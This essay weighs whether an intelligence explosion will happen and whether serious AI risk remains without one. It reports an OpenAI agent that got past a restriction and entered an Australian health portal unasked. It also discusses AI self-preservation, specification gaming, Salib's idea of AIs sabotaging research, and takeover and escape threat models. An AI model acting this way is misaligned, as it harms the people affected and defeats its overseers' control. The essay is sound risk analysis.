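Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI research is much less tidy than this. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he describes it as poking around in data and following intuitions. When his team built a set of models called Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach them to follow instructions also improved their mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no program trying to improve a score would have aimed for. But an AI with enough compute to run many more experiments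 would also have more chances to get lucky.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an outcome in which AI's ability to improve algorithms grows at an accelerating rate, but its ability to do the wider range of work that matters to the economy does not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly raises the possibility that even unlimited compute would leave AI short of human ability where nobody has a reliable way to score answers. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to narrow the range of abilities the loop produces than to stop the loop. If the resulting AI were superhuman only at tasks a computer can check, this would arguably not be a full intelligence explosion.

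### The time each round takes

Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go around the self-improvement loop once. He proves that capability can grow towards infinity at a fixed date (a vertical asymptote on a graph) only if the generation time approaches zero fast enough. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, for example, AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

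Rounds that keep getting shorter do not always produce an asymptote, however much each one adds. If they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date.

In practice, each generation of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord's examples range from seconds, for improving the software wrapped around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can improve a model after its main training without starting again, but nobody knows how much better this can make it.

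A minimum time per round rules out the asymptote but not very fast growth. If each round took a month and doubled capability, capability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and eventually level off. The time each round takes is therefore a better argument against an explosion that takes days than against one that takes a year. Davidson and colleagues likewise consider a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, partly because new models take months to train.

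### Loops that run through chips

A shortage of compute is a serious obstacle to a software-only explosion, which by definition must use existing chips. But AI could also help make more and better chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops and give very rough odds that each would accelerate if AI did all the work in it.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of accelerating on its own |
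|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Training a new model (about three months) | about 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Updating factories and printing new chips (many months) | about 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Building factories (years) | about 80% |

If research effort can't exceed 2K, doubling K doubles the limit, so a software loop that stalls for lack of compute can resume when new chips arrive. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The odds are highest for chip production because doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in their design increases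 output further, as long as there are enough raw materials.

The chip loops would also start later, because chip engineers pass on much of what they know in person rather than in writing, their experiments happen in the physical world, and robotics has progressed slowly. In the most gradual scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, AI would at first advance about as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, and only later reach doubling times of months or less.

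More chips would not raise the ceiling that human work places on research, which depends on the number of researchers and the share of tasks AI can do. Chip production itself needs money and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI already brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, but they warn that electricity or capital could become scarce.

### What AI companies reported in late 2026

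In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the Decrypt article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

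The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was speaking to the *Financial Times*, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), and did not claim that the loop runs by itself. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

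Both accounts could be true, since AI can do much of the work without progress speeding up. The steady index is better evidence about acceleration than a run of releases, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. However, the index can't reflect any changes after October.

In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is encouraging for the software loop and casts some doubt on Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, which reflects a period when frontier models, and so experiments near their size, were growing very quickly. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important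 resource" for AI research, and researchers might not have found those algorithms with fewer chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. By their rough calculation, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Since the arrival of coding agents, the figure has been around 9%, based on AI engineers' own estimates of how much the tools help them. It has been rising recently, so they don't rule out it reaching 15% soon.

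Crossing that threshold might bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose two parts of training cost the same and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that part to a hundredth, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and nearly all of the remaining cost is in the other part.

Lambert expects this sort of friction to persist. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than the last one did, with no loss of efficiency. He thinks AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will undermine all of these assumptions, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. In his 2025 post, he had also doubted that companies so short of compute would let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it.

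One reader of that post, who thinks a software-only explosion is likely, replied that the scenario assumes AI that is better than humans at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts. This is a good answer to the claim that research is too untidy to automate, but it doesn't address a shortage of compute, and it applies only once AI can do the whole job. Until then, we should expect the friction Lambert describes, and Google DeepMind's steady index is consistent with it.

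## Whether serious risk remains without an explosion

AISafety.info maintains that serious risk remains even if friction of this kind prevents an intelligence explosion. It argues that AI can become dangerously capable through ordinary research led by people, that it may then be misaligned or people may misuse it, and that people may fail to correct the problem before it does great harm.

However fast AI progresses, it can have the wrong goals or be used by a criminal. An explosion would make dangerous capabilities more likely, because AI would advance further and sooner. It would also leave much less time to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in rapid succession.

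Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerously capable, a 30% chance that it is then badly misaligned or misused, and a 50% chance that nobody corrects the problem in time. The overall risk is 12%. If slower progress reduces the chance of failing to correct the problem to 10%, the overall risk falls to 2.4%. Ruling out an explosion would then remove four fifths of the risk, but the remaining 2.4% would still be serious.

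### Dangers that need no explosion

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) expected AI that can do most human tasks to pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's future, even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. She objected to sceptics' frequent dismissal of worries about AI on the grounds that an explosion sounded like science fiction. She herself thought an explosion relatively likely.

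Her list of dangers begins with human incentives. Researchers, companies and governments gain from building the most powerful AI they can, as quickly as they can. She saw no particular reason for them to stop at human level, since AI can have more memory, speed and computing power than a brain. This part of her argument requires only that people keep paying for progress, as they did for decades with computer chips. It fails if AI hits a hard limit before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, because incentives can't overcome such a limit.

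Four of the other dangers concern an AI's goals. One is that almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, since more computing power is useful for nearly everything. Another is that an AI may do what people asked for but not what they wanted. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it produced a makeshift radio that picked up such a signal from nearby computers.

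Krakovna also argued that human values are hard to specify. If a stated goal leaves out something people care about, an AI may sacrifice it completely, like a self-driving car that races to the airport with no regard for pedestrians. This example is dated, because current language models learn a great deal of common sense from text. Her next point, that an AI could understand human values perfectly and still not adopt them, holds up better. Similarly, people understand that evolution selected them for reproduction, but they eat sugar because they like it.

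The last danger she lists is that AI is hard to contain. An AI with internet access might copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers might skip precautions that got in their way. In 2015 she recommended keeping AI that was close to general intelligence off the internet. Developers now routinely give internet access to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

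One such agent, built by OpenAI, broke into an Australian government website in 2026. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed both public and non-public files. ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that the website held aggregate statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent got around a restriction after the site denied it information, though nobody had asked it to. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend".

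The incident shows that a present-day AI can break into a computer system without a malicious user or an intelligence explosion. It does not show an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown. The harm was also nowhere near existential, since the agent accessed no personal information and Marles described the files as not particularly sensitive.

### Taking control before improving itself

AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, takes up Krakovna's point and compares two thresholds. An AI can start an explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. It gains a "decisive strategic advantage" once it is so much better than humanity at shaping the world that people can no longer effectively interfere. If AI is better at seizing power than at AI research, it could cross the second threshold without crossing the first. It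 might find a weakness that people would never think of, or be good enough at some other kind of engineering to build machines that outcompete humans.

AlexMennen offers this only as a plausibility argument, and part of it is out of date. In 2017 AI could do little AI programming, so it was reasonable to guess that such work would stay unusually hard for it, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The argument for risk doesn't depend on AI being bad at research, though. A shortage of compute could prevent an explosion even if AI were an excellent researcher, and people could still make it more capable in other ways.

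AlexMennen also gives reasons why a world without an explosion would be safer. An AI with a smaller lead over humans would be more likely to fail if it tried to take control. People would have a better chance of containing it, seeing the danger coming and noticing when its goals were wrong. It would also be less able to exploit any difference between the goals they gave it and the ones they meant. Although AlexMennen argues that risk remains without an explosion, AlexMennen suggests that work done far in advance should focus disproportionately on explosions, because people could deal with the other dangers later.

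### If AI does not want to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib gives a different reason to doubt an explosion. He argues that a better AI would threaten the AI that built it, just as a superhuman AI would threaten people. In his example, an AI has learned to value bending metal into paper clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting the clips is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is likely to win.

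Researchers have seen AI learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Salib thinks an AI would probably understand this danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later be able to ensure that a successor shared its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human level, at least if AIs can decide whether to improve themselves. They may not have that choice, because AI companies direct their systems to help build new models. Salib also grants that people could push AI past human level directly.

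Salib's argument also assumes much of what makes AI dangerous, because the AI must have its own goals and protect them against its developers' wishes. He suggests that such AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware to stop them from building better AI. Such sabotage might prevent an explosion, but people would already have lost control of their AI systems.

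Salib writes that even AI short of superintelligence could pose dangers "on the order of nuclear war or pandemics". It might hack, deceive people or control weapons of its own accord, and people might use it for bioterrorism or chemical warfare. He wants regulators to redouble their attention to these risks while lowering their overall estimate of existential risk. But his paper is about self-improvement, so he does little to establish how likely these dangers are.

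### Serious harm and existential harm

Thorstad would say that even a danger on the scale of nuclear war is not necessarily existential. He points to growing agreement that humanity would probably survive even if someone used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone. People who predict an existential catastrophe have to show that AI could do more harm than that.

The best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe comes from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They hold that an intelligence explosion would give one AI project a large enough lead for its AI to dominate the world, and that this AI might well have goals incompatible with human survival. Thorstad argues that doubt about the explosion should therefore lower concern about existential risk. He commends attempts to argue for the risk without an explosion, but thinks they have more to prove.

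People who argue that serious risk remains without an intelligence explosion have to explain how one AI could become dominant when its rivals had time to compete and people had time to react. AlexMennen answers that many AIs could gain power over humans without any of them dominating the others. This is possible, but AIs with conflicting goals might also restrain one another, and people might use some of them against the rest.

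They also have to explain where an AI would get enough power. Joseph Carlsmith's argument relies on fairly mundane abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting access to weapons. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith has not shown in enough detail how these could lead to an existential catastrophe. One reply is that AI could still become far more capable than people without an explosion, only more slowly. That makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, but it doesn't fill in the missing steps, and neither do Krakovna and Salib.

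Thorstad's remaining argument is that safety research may not be urgent. If dangerous AI is far off, today's research may be useless for it, just as methods designed for older rule-based programs may be useless for deep learning. Later generations may also be richer and better informed. These were better reasons to wait when AI did little of a research laboratory's work. If ordinary progress could produce dangerous abilities within years, there is reason to prepare now, even without an explosion.

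The forum post *Strengthening the argument for intrinsic AI safety* ties existential risk to unbounded exponential growth, so the case for that risk would be weaker if growth followed an S-curve and levelled off. But pandemics, one of the post's examples, also follow S-curves, and their death toll depends on how high infections get before they level off. AI could likewise become dangerous before it levels off.

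### Whether human organisations would stay in control

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) gives a reason to expect a slow transition. It distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things like technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person. If machines overtake people in techne, they will probably pass some people long before others, so the transition would be prolonged and human organisations could control AI.

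A clever enough machine is not automatically powerful. A government has far more techne (practical knowledge and tools) than any of its employees, and an AI that was merely cleverer than each of them might not be a match for it. But AI doesn't have to build up techne from nothing, as humanity did. It can learn from what people have written and use the tools they have made, which may shorten the transition.

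People may also fail to control AI even if they are able to. Krakovna doubted that governments could keep up even if AI took months or years to reach human level or beyond. She noted that people are bad at coordinating, and that a malicious or overzealous group could go too far even if everyone else was careful.

The Australian breach gives some support to both sides. ABC News reports that the country's security agencies had not detected it, and that OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, nearly eight weeks earlier, while Coker puts it in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays within the government too. But officials then closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and started an inquiry. The delay mattered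 little because the harm was small. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as today, eight weeks would bring roughly a year and a half of progress at today's pace.

Jebari and Lundborg conclude that people should work on strategies for controlling AI instead of assuming that control is impossible. This advice makes sense only if AI needs to be controlled.

### Whether the remaining problems are ordinary ones

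Some people on AI forums suspect a bait and switch. When they question whether an intelligence explosion will happen, they hear about other problems instead, which seem to them small, similar to those of other technologies, and solvable in the normal way. On this view, slower progress makes the world safe by default, because people will solve problems as they arise.

Recent cyberattacks partly support this. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI lets the attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but the NCSC found that they exploit no new weaknesses. Established security practices still work, though organisations that neglect them have less room for error.

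A familiar problem can still grow too large for the usual response. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the UK's cyber chief, Richard Horne, warns that attackers can exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". AI also helps defenders find and fix these weaknesses. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. These attacks show that people already misuse AI, but they provide little evidence about existential risk.

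Working things out as we go is a good strategy when people can see a mistake, survive it and learn from it. Aviation became much safer because investigators studied crashes. This would not work for an engineered pandemic that killed most people, or for an AI that nobody could shut down. The forum objection fails for harms like these, but it is fair to ask for evidence that they are likely.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as speculative ones. He finds no evidence from 2023 to 2025 of sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that developers could not fix. He thinks that talk of extinction distracts from the power of a few companies and helps them present themselves as the only credible guardians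 of safety.

He also points out that annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores on MMLU can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. The spending figures support Krakovna's point about incentives.

As El Louadi says, nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence. But nobody could observe one before it was built, so this tells us little about what would happen afterwards. He also ranks the risks by how much evidence there is for each, not by how much harm each could do. Most of his evidence is against an explosion, and the argument that serious risk remains doesn't depend on one. The concentration of power, which he considers well documented, is arguably a serious risk even without an explosion.

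### How much time helps

Slower progress gives people more warning and more chances to correct mistakes, but it doesn't by itself make the worst possible outcome less severe. That severity depends on how capable AI eventually becomes and what people allow it to control. Slower progress also leaves more years in which something could go wrong.

Suppose that once AI is dangerously capable, there is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 2.5% over five years and about 22% over fifty. If people use the time to halve the annual risk every five years, the fifty-year total falls to about 5%. Slow progress therefore helps much more if people learn from incidents like the one in Australia than if they treat each harmless failure as evidence that nothing serious can happen.
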